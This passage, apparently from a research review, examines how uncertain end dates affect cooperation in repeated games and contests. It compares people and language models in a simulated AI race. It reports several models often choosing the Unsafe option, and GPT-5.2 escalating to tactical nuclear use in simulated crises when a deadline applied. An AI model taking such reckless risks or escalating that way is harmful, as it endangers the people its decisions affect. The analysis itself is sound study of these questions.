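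Other experiments have given weaker support. Normann and Wallace found no significant difference in average cooperation between a known end and a random one, although the stopping rule may have affected play near the end. In *Cooperation in indefinite games*, Smyth and Rodet separately tested the effects of a game's length and uncertainty about its end. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Red Queen Game, where each player has three choices instead of two. Length significantly affected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in the Red Queen Game once participants had experience. Whether the end was known made no significant difference in either game.

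A known end may even help players cooperate when they can respond to each other almost at once. Bigoni and colleagues found that people cooperated more easily in near-continuous time when they knew how long the game would last than when it stopped at random. Players still defected near the known end, but they did so later as they gained experience. One possible reason cooperation was harder with random stopping is that a game with a constant chance of stopping at each moment ends before its average duration about 63% of the time, so many pairs have little time to establish cooperation. A known duration guarantees them that time, and the temptation to defect at the end does little harm if the rival can respond within a second.

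The evidence that a longer expected game increases cooperation is therefore stronger than the evidence that uncertainty itself does, probably because people don't carry backward induction very far. If players with a known end cooperate until the last round or two, removing the known end can increase cooperation only in those rounds, and the uncertainty may reduce it somewhat in earlier ones.

### Contests, where restraint means spending less

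Brookins and colleagues studied a game closer to a race, in which two players compete over several rounds, each with its own prize of 120 points. In each round, both players choose how much to spend, from 0 to 120 points, and neither gets back what they spend. A player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, so a player who spends 30 points against a rival's 10 has a 75% chance. If neither spends anything, each has a 50% chance.

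In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both players to spend 30. Each then wins half the time and earns 60 − 30 = 30 points on average. Both would do better if neither spent anything, because each would still win half the time and would earn 60 on average. But a player whose rival spends nothing can spend 1 point, win for certain and earn 119.

No level of spending is dominant, unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The best reply to a rival who spends x is √(120x) − x, which is about 25 if the rival spends 10, 30 if the rival spends 30, and about 25 again if the rival spends 60. So a player does better to hold back somewhat against a very aggressive rival than to match its spending.

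With a known end, the theory implies by backward induction that players spend 30 in every round. With a random end, players can threaten to spend 30 in every later round if anyone spends more than zero. This threat can keep spending at zero only if the continuation probability is at least 59/89, or 0.663, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma threshold with T = 119, R = 60 and P = 30. Brookins and colleagues chose one probability above this threshold, 0.8, and one below it, 0.5.

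That gives a clear prediction about zero spending but a weaker one about the effect of length. At a continuation probability of 0.5, players cannot sustain zero spending, but by the same reasoning they can sustain spending of 4 points each. The most cooperative outcomes at the two lengths therefore differ by only 4 points out of a possible 120. The difference between a known and a random end is much larger, with spending of 30 points under a known end compared with 4 under a random end in the shorter game and 0 in the longer one.

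Brookins and colleagues also varied how the prize is awarded. In half of the sessions, one player won the whole prize, and in the other half, the two players split it in proportion to their spending. A player who cares only about average earnings should spend the same in both cases. If people enjoy winning for its own sake, they should spend more when the winner takes everything.

The 240 participants at Chapman University each played ten matches, with a new partner each time. For each prize rule, 40 people played each random game and 20 played each fixed one. These are the average amounts they spent in the first rounds of their matches:

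| Length of match | Winner takes all | Prize divided by spending |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two rounds | 39.3 | 48.5 |
| Two rounds on average, random end | 43.1 | 51.8 |
| Exactly five rounds | 31.4 | 33.7 |
| Five rounds on average, random end | 32.0 | 40.1 |

None of these groups came close to the cooperative outcome, and all spent more than 30 on average. In every pair of groups with the same average game length, people spent slightly more when the end was random, the opposite of the prediction. Brookins and colleagues found no significant difference for the two longer games.

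Spending did fall with game length, by about 11 to 12 points in games with a random end. However, it also fell by 8 to 15 points in games with a fixed end, where the theory implies no change. Practice may explain part of this. Players usually overspend in contest experiments, and here they generally cut back as they played. The longer games gave them about 50 rounds to learn instead of 20. Practice can't explain all of it, because when the winner took all and the end was random, players in the longer games were estimated to spend about 12 points less from the first round.

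### What changed between 2018 and 2021

According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, the data do not support the prediction about length, but that conclusion depends partly on how one measures experience. For winner-take-all contests, Brookins and colleagues compared people who had played the same number of rounds, and the difference between the longer and shorter random games was soon no longer significant. But by round 20, players in the shorter games were in their tenth match, while those in the longer games were starting their fourth or seventh. If one compares players by matches instead, spending fell by about 2.4 points per match in both groups, and the gap between them stayed roughly the same.

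The data were also too noisy to rule out a useful effect of uncertainty. In the longer winner-take-all contests, a random end raised spending by an estimated 0.6 points, with a standard error of 5.65. That is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points, a third of average spending, to a rise of nearly 12. Twenty people in a single session played each game with a fixed end, so anything peculiar to that session would look like an effect of knowing the end.

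Brookins and colleagues then collected an entirely new set of data, with better procedures and clearer instructions. The published article, Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2021), in *Indefinitely repeated contests*, replaces the working paper and reports different results:

| Prediction | Working paper, 2018 | Published article, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People spend less when the expected contest is longer | Not supported overall | Supported, but the effect weakens with experience |
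| People spend less with a random end than with a known end of the same expected length | No significant difference | Supported |
| People spend the same under both prize rules | They spend more when the prize is divided | They spend more when the prize is divided, but only in longer treatments with more contests |

The published result should take precedence, and it is the best evidence that an uncertain end restrains people competing for a prize. The same researchers' earlier null result from a similar design still suggests some caution about the size of the effect, which may depend on how well participants understand the stopping rule or may be too small for a moderate sample to detect. Brookins and colleagues noted in 2018 that Lugovskyy and colleagues (2017) also found limited support for the theory in repeated public-goods games, where people decide how much to contribute to a common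 fund. Players in both kinds of game have many possible choices, which makes it harder for a pair to settle on a cooperative one and to recognise a departure from it.

People did not spend more when the winner took everything, which they would have done if they valued winning for its own sake. This matters for races because it suggests that an all-or-nothing prize is not enough to make people compete harder, at least when there is a new prize in every round.

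### Precaution against a shared loss

An uncertain end can also mean that people don't know how long they have to prevent something bad. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*. Their participants, mostly students in Brussels, played in 41 groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common account each round. If the account held at least 120 units when the game ended, everybody kept what they had left. Otherwise, everybody had a 90% chance of losing it.

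A fair share is 20 units, since six such contributions make 120. But each player would prefer the others to contribute. Someone who gives nothing while the other five give 24 each keeps all 40 units, and the others keep 16 each.

The game lasted ten rounds on average in all three versions, and the researchers tested whether participants understood this before they began. One version lasted exactly ten rounds. The low-uncertainty version had eight guaranteed rounds, then a one in three chance of stopping after round 8 and each later round. The high-uncertainty version had six guaranteed rounds, then a one in five chance of stopping after round 6 and each later round. The standard deviation of the length is about 2.4 rounds in the low-uncertainty version and 4.5 in the high-uncertainty version.

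If m rounds are guaranteed, the average length is ten rounds when the stopping probability is 1/(11 − m). These instructions therefore give the correct average, unlike those for the AI race experiment.

A group gains nothing by contributing slowly, because 120 units cost the same in any round. A perfectly coordinated group would therefore reach the target before the game could end. The next table, calculated from the stopping rules, gives the contributions this requires and the chance that the game lasts long enough for slower plans to reach the target.

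| Round in which the group reaches 120 | Units needed per round | Chance of lasting that long, low uncertainty | Chance of lasting that long, high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 17.1 | 100% | 80% |
| 8 | 15.0 | 100% | 64% |
| 9 | 13.3 | 67% | 51% |
| 10 | 12.0 | 44% | 41% |

A group that plans for the average length of ten rounds is more likely than not to fail under either random rule. But a group that wants to be safe under high uncertainty needs 20 of the 24 units its members can give each round, so together they can hold back only four.

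### Earlier contributions, but not more success

Groups with a known end contributed about 12 units per round, just enough to reach the target in round 10. Groups with a random end gave more in the early rounds, and those with high uncertainty gave the most in the first five. In their preprint, Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that successful groups under both random rules reached the target around round 8. This was safe under low uncertainty, but under high uncertainty there was a 36% chance that the game would end before round 8.

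| | Known end | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Groups that reached the target | 8 (67%) | 9 (64%) | 7 (47%) |
| Players in successful groups who gave less than 20 | 9 (19%) | 13 (24%) | 13 (31%) |
| Players in successful groups who gave exactly 20 | 21 (44%) | 17 (31%) | 8 (19%) |
| Players in successful groups who gave more than 20 | 18 (38%) | 24 (44%) | 21 (50%) |

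The published article describes success as lower under high uncertainty, but the preprint reports no statistically significant differences between the three versions (p = 0.50). Two more successes among the 15 groups would have brought the rate to 60%.

The games with high uncertainty also happened to be short. The preprint's counts of groups still playing in each round imply an average of about 8.5 rounds instead of the expected ten. Eight of the 15 games ended in round 6 or 7, compared with the five or six expected under the stopping rule, and only two lasted beyond round 9, compared with about six expected. The eight groups that failed played 7.25 rounds on average. In the version with low uncertainty, the average was about 10.2. Some of the failures under high uncertainty may therefore be due to an unusual run of short games, and a larger sample might show a smaller gap.

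This bad luck can't explain the earlier contributions, the study's strongest result, because every group played at least six rounds and the increase was already visible in the first five. By contrast, Fernández Domingos and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, uncertainty about how much people needed to contribute made them less willing to give. Not knowing when a race ends could likewise affect behaviour differently from not knowing how much progress it requires.

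### Unequal shares and reciprocity

Contributions also became more unequal. Among players in successful groups, the proportion who gave exactly the fair share fell from 44% when the end was known to 19% when it was highly uncertain. Fernández Domingos and colleagues call this polarisation and suggest that some people plan for a short game and others for a long one.

Part of the difference in the share of fair contributors has a simpler explanation. With ten known rounds, a player can give exactly 20 units by giving 2 in every round, and 10 of the 21 fair contributors in successful groups did that. No equally simple rule works when the length is random. If those ten had given some other total, the share of fair contributors under the known end would have been 11 of 48, or about 23%, not far above the 19% under high uncertainty. The categories are also crude, because players who give 22 units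 and players who give 40 both count as generous. Players in a group also influence each other, so the 42 people in successful groups under high uncertainty amount to only seven independent cases.

When the end was random, players in successful groups tended to give more if the others in their group had given more in the previous round. The correlation was 0.28 with low uncertainty and 0.27 with high uncertainty. With a known end, the correlation in successful groups was slightly negative and not significant. In groups that failed, it was not significant under any of the three rules.

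Fernández Domingos and colleagues interpret this correlation as reciprocity that helps groups succeed. Part of it could come from timing. If all players give a lot early and less later, their contributions will rise and fall together even if nobody responds to anyone else. The researchers examined the two halves of the game separately and included the half as a variable in a regression. These steps account for some of the timing effect, but not for a gradual decline within each half. Causation could also run the other way, because people may find it easier to reciprocate in a group that is already doing well.

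Their evolutionary model offers a reason why reciprocity might be advantageous when the end is uncertain. It includes players who always give 0, 2 or 4 units and two types who respond to their group. Reciprocal players give 2 units in the first round. After that, they give 4 if the other five members gave at least 10 in the previous round, and nothing otherwise. Compensators do roughly the reverse, giving 4 when the others have given little. Six reciprocal players contribute 12 units in round 1 and 24 in every later round, so they reach the target in round 6, the earliest the game can end under high uncertainty. Six players who always give 2 need all ten rounds.

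In the model, always giving 2 is stable only when the end is known, and reciprocal players become the most common contributors when it is uncertain. This fits the experiment, but it is not an independent test because the researchers chose the strategies to resemble what participants had done. The preprint also appears to be wrong in treating a group that always gives 2 as certain to succeed under every rule. Under high uncertainty, such a group has only a 41% chance of getting the ten rounds it needs. If the results rely on this assumption, the model overstates how often groups succeed when the end is uncertain, though perhaps not by much, since few players would always give 2 in that case.

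### Waiting for others to pay

An uncertain end makes people contribute earlier because the game might end while they wait, before the group has contributed enough. Suppose a group needs only 4 more units, and a player who knows this has 20 left. If the player contributes the 4 units now, they keep 16. If they wait and someone else contributes in the same round, they keep all 20.

When the end is known and at least one more round remains, a player can wait at no risk, because it can still pay in the next round if nobody else has. Waiting is therefore worthwhile however small the chance that someone else will pay. Under the high-uncertainty rule, once the guaranteed rounds are over, a player who waits while nobody else pays faces a 20% chance that the game ends before it can pay. Its expected holding is then 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 2 = 13.2 units, where the 2 is the expected value of a 10% chance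 of keeping 20 units after a failure. Waiting in these rounds makes sense only if the chance that someone else will pay is at least 41%.

The probability of stopping after the guaranteed rounds matters more here than the spread of possible lengths. Under the low-uncertainty rule, the game is more likely to stop after each round once the guaranteed rounds end, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 54%. If a regulator guarantees a long quiet period followed by a high chance of closure, people may therefore wait through the quiet period and then hurry at its end.

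Theoretical models of these games give similar results. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite models by Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) and by Hilbe and colleagues (2013) in which players should delay their contributions when they know when disaster will strike. In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2018) modeled a risk of shared loss that recurs over several rounds. They found that waiting succeeds only if players know when they have to contribute and contributions can remove the risk. Otherwise, early action did better.

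When participants in Brussels knew when the game would end, they did not wait as long as they could have to contribute. They contributed at a nearly even pace, with a small dip after round 5 and a recovery in round 10. The uncertain end therefore moved contributions forward from the middle of the game rather than from a rush at the end. The effect might be larger among people who plan more strategically.

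### Why precaution and speed respond differently

In all these experiments, the cooperative or cautious choice differs from Safe work in a race. A player in a contest loses what it spends for certain, gets only a chance at that round's prize, and gains no advantage in the next round. Unsafe work in the AI race game brings an immediate payoff and a lasting lead. A player who would spend less in a contest for fear of later retaliation may still choose Unsafe in a race, because retaliation cannot take away its lead.

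Lower spending does not necessarily make a race safer. Precautions cost money, so a firm that responds to an uncertain end by spending less on the race as a whole might cut its spending on safety too. The contest experiments measure how much people waste on competing with each other, not how much danger they accept.

Contributions accumulate in the collective-risk game, as they do in a race but not in the other games, so an uncertain end makes it urgent to reach the required total early. Hurrying makes everyone safer in the collective-risk game because the total consists of precautions, but in a race the total is progress, and the quickest way to add to it is Unsafe work. For example, at a maximum private risk of 0.6, an uncertain end moves the best round to turn Unsafe against a Conditionally Safe rival from round 9 to round 5, which raises the average number of Unsafe rounds from one to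 five.

The two games also differ in who bears the losses. When a group misses its target, all six members face the same danger, so each has a reason to pay even if the others benefit. A setback in the AI race affects only the player who took the risk. If it also harmed the rival, each player would have some reason to keep the other safe, and the race would be closer to the game played in Brussels.

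A direct test would run the AI race with two groups, one that knows the race will last nine rounds and one that faces a random end averaging nine rounds. It would need to record both when and how often players choose Unsafe, because an uncertain end might lead players to take risks earlier without changing how many they take overall. Fernández Domingos and Han gave all their participants an uncertain end, so their experiment can show how people behave in such a race, but not how much the uncertainty affects their behaviour.

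## How people and language models behave in an AI race with an uncertain end

In that experiment, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, whether the maximum private risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. At 90%, this greatly reduced their earnings. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, and the winner chooses Unsafe six times and the loser four times, which is close to the average rate at that level. The winner then has a 60% chance of a setback, and the two players earn an average of about 29 points each, calculated from the published rules. If both had chosen Safe in every round, they would have earned 59 each.

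### The participants and the failed predictions

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants first had to pass a comprehension test, which 27 people failed five times. They then raced online against a randomly matched rival, with two minutes for each decision. They received £2 for taking part, and the prize of 100 points was worth another £2. Another 87 people ran out of time outside the race, and 340 completed the experiment.

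The researchers registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before they collected data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected each person's taste for risk to influence their choices. To measure it, they first had participants pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an equal chance of 2 or 70 points.

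Neither expectation held up. The 10% level in the next table was not part of the original plan.

| Maximum private risk | Dates of the sessions | People analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 on | Share from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | November 2024 to July 2025 | 97 | 64.0% | 69% |
| 60% | June and July 2024 | 105 | 55.8% | 23% |
| 90% | August to October 2024 | 136 | 56.4% | 43% |

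The rates of Unsafe play at 60% and 90% risk differ by 0.6 percentage points. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of risk. It is very unlikely to have missed an effect as large as the one in the researchers' evolutionary model. In the main version of that model, Unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% between these two risk levels.

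The riskiness of a person's gamble also barely predicted how often that person chose Unsafe. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a correlation of −0.015 between the two. People who picked the safest gamble and people who picked the riskiest behaved almost alike in the race.

### Whether more risk made people safer

Fernández Domingos and Han revised their model after seeing that many participants opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. The new version predicted clearer differences at low risk, so they added the 10% group to test it. As predicted, people in that group chose Unsafe more often than those in the 60% and 90% groups, by about eight percentage points. A figure caption describes this difference the wrong way round, but the researchers' test statistics and summary table show more Unsafe play at 10%.

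The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. The difference is barely significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.049 for each of the two higher risk levels), and the test treats all participants as independent, although the two people in a pair influence each other. The sessions for the three risk levels also ran one after another and drew different mixes of people. More than two-thirds of the 10% group came from South Africa, but less than a quarter of the 60% group did. In the 10% sessions, 27% of recruits ran out of time outside the race, compared with 12% in the 60% sessions.

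When the researchers ran a regression that accounts for pairs and for personal characteristics such as nationality, the differences between the risk levels were no longer significant. They lack significance even in the version that leaves out the history of the race, which Fernández Domingos and Han suggest explains Unsafe play after round 1 better than the risk level does. The data are therefore weak evidence that higher risk made people somewhat more careful, and fairly strong evidence that it didn't make them nearly as careful as the theory predicts.

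### Matching the rival

The clearest pattern was that people tended to do what their rival had just done. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions from round 2 onward with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. In the simplest model that includes the race's history, those odds were 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival chose Unsafe.

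An uncertain end can support restraint only if players expect Unsafe choices to have consequences in later rounds, which requires this kind of response. In the collective-risk experiment in Brussels, successful groups reciprocated only when the end was random. The AI race had no comparison group with a known end, so it is unclear whether the uncertain end produced the response there.

The size of the effect also depends on the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression allowed each pair of players to have its own general level of Unsafe play. In that regression, when players had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were only a third higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe, and the estimate fell just short of significance. In the comparable version of the main analysis, the odds nearly doubled.

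The two figures differ partly because of how each analysis handles pairs that consistently chose Unsafe. The main analysis counts such pairs as evidence of matching, while the preregistered analysis attributes most of their behaviour to each pair's general level of Unsafe choices. Since the researchers paired people at random, that general level probably partly reflects the players' influence on each other. The smaller estimate may therefore understate how much people matched their rivals, and the larger one may overstate how quickly they did.

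The two analyses give conflicting results on how a player's last choice affects the next one. The main analysis shows no clear effect. In the preregistered analysis, if the rival was Safe in the last round, the odds of choosing Unsafe are only about half as high for a player who was Unsafe in that round as for one who was Safe. This conflict leaves open whether people tend to repeat an Unsafe choice or to alternate, although Fernández Domingos and Han describe the results as consistent.

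People who opened with Unsafe had 23% to 34% higher odds of choosing it later, depending on the version of the main analysis. The effect is not significant at the 5% level in the most complete version.

Together, all these factors predict individual decisions poorly. Pham and colleagues trained a program on the same data to predict each choice from both players' last choices, the lead, the risk level and the round number. On decisions left out of the training data, its accuracy averaged over Safe and Unsafe choices was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

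### What a lead can tell us

The title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper mentions falling behind, but the evidence for its effect is weaker than the evidence for matching. When the regression includes the lead as a single factor, people who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, although this estimate is not significant at the 5% level. Falling behind is associated with more Unsafe choices only when the regression lets the effect of the lead vary with what both players did in the previous round.

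The next table shows the change in the log-odds of an Unsafe choice for each extra step of lead, calculated from the published coefficients. A negative number means players further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe.

| Previous round | Main analysis | Preregistered analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.17 | +0.06 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.08 | +0.11 |
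| Both Unsafe | +0.21 | +0.30 |

After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind took more risks. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would do so about 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. This association is barely significant in the main analysis (p = 0.048) and is not significant if the regression omits the first-round choice (p = 0.11). It also applies to a minority of decisions. At the overall Unsafe rate of 58%, two players choosing independently would both choose Safe in about one round in six.

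The published results do not include margins of error for the other three rows, so even their signs are uncertain. The results do not support a general rule that people take more risks whenever they are behind.

The effect of being ahead in this game is hard to isolate, partly because a lead results from past choices. An Unsafe round gains half a step more than a Safe one, so a player one step ahead has chosen Unsafe exactly two more times than the rival. People inclined to play Unsafe therefore tend to be ahead, which could hide a real tendency to become more careful once in the lead. An experimenter could separate this tendency from players' prior inclinations by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

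By the same arithmetic, the winner of a race must have chosen Unsafe more often than the loser. Fernández Domingos and Han report that winners tended to have higher Unsafe rates, and Pham and colleagues found a difference of 16 percentage points for people and about 20 for language models. They treat this as a limited similarity between people and models, but the rules guarantee the direction of the gap, so only its size may be informative.

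The findings about rivals, leads and first choices come from exploratory analyses done after the predictions failed, and Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these associations may not be causal. The analyses also do not show whether people who fell behind were chasing the prize or had given up on it and were collecting the higher round payments. The researchers surveyed participants about their reasons after the race but do not report the answers.

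### What the experiment leaves open about the end

Every participant played under the same five-round rule, which meant that a race could not end in rounds 1 to 4 but could end after any round from the fifth on. Fernández Domingos and Han do not compare behaviour in the first four rounds with behaviour in later ones.

At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, the best round to switch to Unsafe against a Conditionally Safe rival is round 5, because it is the first that could decide the race. A jump in Unsafe play in that round would suggest that people had planned around the stopping rule, though four rounds of experience or a lead to defend could also explain it.

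The reanalysis by Pham and colleagues hints that timing matters. Round number accounted for 20% of the predictive weight in their program for people, second to the rival's last choice at 48%. They do not report whether Unsafe play rose or fell over the race. The expected number of remaining rounds is constant from round 5 on, so a steady trend after that point would need another explanation, such as a mistaken belief that the end was getting closer.

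The instructions also gave the mistaken average of ten rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han argue that this should not have influenced anyone because they discovered the error only after collecting the data, but participants had still read the wrong number. Someone who remembered the average better than the 20% stopping probability might have treated round 10 as the likely end and saved their Unsafe choices for it. All three groups read the same sentence, so the error is unlikely to explain the differences between risk levels.

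### Seven language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published a study of seven language models in this race. Each model played against a copy of itself under the same stopping rule that the human participants had. These are the Unsafe rates for the five models with published figures at each risk level, based on ten races per cell. The figures for people exclude round 1.

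| Maximum private risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Google's Gemini models chose Safe more often as the risk rose. The two OpenAI models hardly responded to the risk. One mostly chose Safe, and the other chose Unsafe about half the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 33%.

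Opus 5 had the simplest policy. According to Pham and colleagues, it was Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at high risk. If the three levels were equally common, its average of 33% implies that it was nearly always Safe at 60% as well. This is what two identical players should do to earn the most together, since mutual Unsafe play pays slightly more than mutual Safe play at a maximum risk of 10% and much less at 60% or 90%. (The researchers also place all of its races in groups that open with two Safe choices, which is hard to reconcile with constant Unsafe play at low risk.)

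The round number did not help predict Opus 5's choices, so the possibility of the race ending from round 5 on made no visible difference to them. In theory, a player facing a Safe rival gains by turning Unsafe late in the race, but Opus 5 apparently did not try this at high risk. It only ever played a copy of itself, so these results do not show how it would respond to a rival that did.

Over the first five rounds, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, compared with 56% for people. These similar averages can mislead, because the rival's last choice, which best predicted people's choices, carried only 7% of the predictive weight for the model. None of the factors predicted the model's choices much better than chance.

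People also varied more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the first five rounds of 760 players' races into 11 typical patterns. All 11 occurred among people, while GPT-5-nano followed only three of them in 95% of cases. The comparison favours the human group because it sets 340 different people against 60 runs of the same model, and a single person who played 60 races might look just as repetitive. Still, it suggests that researchers who fill a simulated industry with copies of one model will see less variety than they would among people.

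### Whether the models can follow the race

A model may give a valid answer in each round without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could recall the rules, reconstruct the current position and work out the consequences of a choice. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba that is not one of the seven.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
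| Look up the payoff of one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current position | 37.0% |
| Update the position after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen could state that an Unsafe choice gains 1.5 steps but often failed to add the steps up. A model with this weakness can't sensibly weigh a lead against a growing risk of a setback or plan around a 20% stopping probability. The result shows that good recall of the rules doesn't prove understanding. It doesn't show whether Opus 5 or the Gemini models have the same weakness, and the seven models have not been directly checked for it.

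The researchers also used Qwen to test how much the presentation of the game matters. In one comparison, they added a card showing the player's immediate payoff, progress and private risk for each combination of choices. Unsafe play rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the margins of error overlap. The card may have drawn attention to the immediate payoffs, which always favour Unsafe. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, so most of the difference built up in later rounds, as each choice changed the position the model faced next.

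In another test, Pham and colleagues told eight different stories around the same rules and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed Qwen's behaviour when P stood for Safe, one of them by 34 percentage points over whole races, but none did when Q stood for Safe. Qwen updated the position correctly only 12.5% of the time in this version, so it was probably responding to the wording and not to the incentives. Pham and colleagues decline to treat the result as evidence about strategy.

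Direct instructions had an even larger effect, including on the stronger models. The researchers described the company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most fond of risk raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points across the models tested. Among people, average Unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% across the six gambles. If a company uses a language model to make decisions in a race, rewording a sentence about its attitude to risk could change the outcome more than raising the actual risk from 10% to 90% did in the experiments.

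### Races between three to five companies

Real races often have more than two competitors. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Number of players | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe far more often in these larger races than in the two-player game, where it did so 54% of the time, but the researchers had no matched two-player condition and warn against attributing the difference to the number of players.

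The payoffs are one reason for caution, because adding companies makes safety less rewarding even before anyone reacts to the extra competition. More companies share the same 4 points in each round, while a Safe company still loses 1 point for its precautions. If everybody is Safe, each company earns 1 point per round in a race of two, earns nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 points in a race of five. A calculation from the published rules shows that companies earn more if all are Safe than if all are Unsafe only when the maximum risk is above 0.13 in a race of two, or above 0.33 in a race of five.

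The effect of position in the race varied by model and prompt. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 19.7% of the time when it was in first place or tied for it, and 33.1% when it was last. When the prompt described an executive who liked risk, the order reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63.2% of the time when leading and 50.2% when last. Pham and colleagues think the reversal arises because players who often choose Unsafe get ahead, a problem that also affects the human data. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost identically in every position.

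### Changing the stopping probability

Neither study of the AI race varied the rule that ends it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) varied such a rule in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of its main tournaments, two language models competed against ten fixed strategies, such as cooperating until the other player defects. Players met in pairs, and successful ones became more numerous over five phases. The models knew the payoffs and the probability that a match would stop after each round.

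The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the earlier worked examples. Permanent retaliation can therefore support cooperation if the stopping probability is at most 50%, which includes 10% and 25% but not 75%. These are the cooperation rates of the newer pair of models, with the expected lengths calculated from the stopping rule and its 30-round cap.

| Stopping probability | Expected rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
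|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 4.0 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini followed the theory closely. It cooperated less as the expected match became shorter, and almost never cooperated when the threat of retaliation was too weak to matter. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to, and other players exploited it until it disappeared from the tournament.

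GPT-4o mini may have cooperated more at 75% only because it had fewer chances to retaliate. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that it became an unconditional cooperator, but three-quarters of those matches ended after a single round, so most decisions were opening moves, and this model opened by cooperating. On the few occasions when a rival defected and the match went on, it retaliated in five cases out of six, about the same proportion as in the longer matches, so its rule may hardly have changed. Gemini's collapse can't have the same cause, because its opening moves changed as well.

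The models wrote a short explanation before each choice, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of these explanations. At a stopping probability of 75%, nearly all of Gemini's explanations mentioned how long the match might last, compared with three of the ten sampled from GPT-4o mini. In one case, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance of stopping but cooperated to try to build trust. At 25%, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the decisions where it mentioned the match's possible length and in 81.6% of the others. The explanations may not give the true causes of the choices, but they are consistent with the difference in behaviour.

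In the experiment, one model responded strongly to expected match length and the other did not. The design did not isolate the effect of uncertainty, because every match had a random end and a higher stopping probability also made the matches shorter. The researchers ran each tournament only once. Both models are also small and old by the standards of 2026, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how current models behave.

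### Deadlines in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers a closer comparison between a known end and an open one, though in a very different setting. Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose an action, without seeing the other's current choice. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale where 0 is a return to the starting position, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

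Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline in the scenario. The other nine had none, but the simulation stopped them after 40 turns. The next table shows each model's wins against the other two.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median of its highest action in each game was 175, a form of nuclear posturing, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in every game with a deadline and in 17% of games without one.

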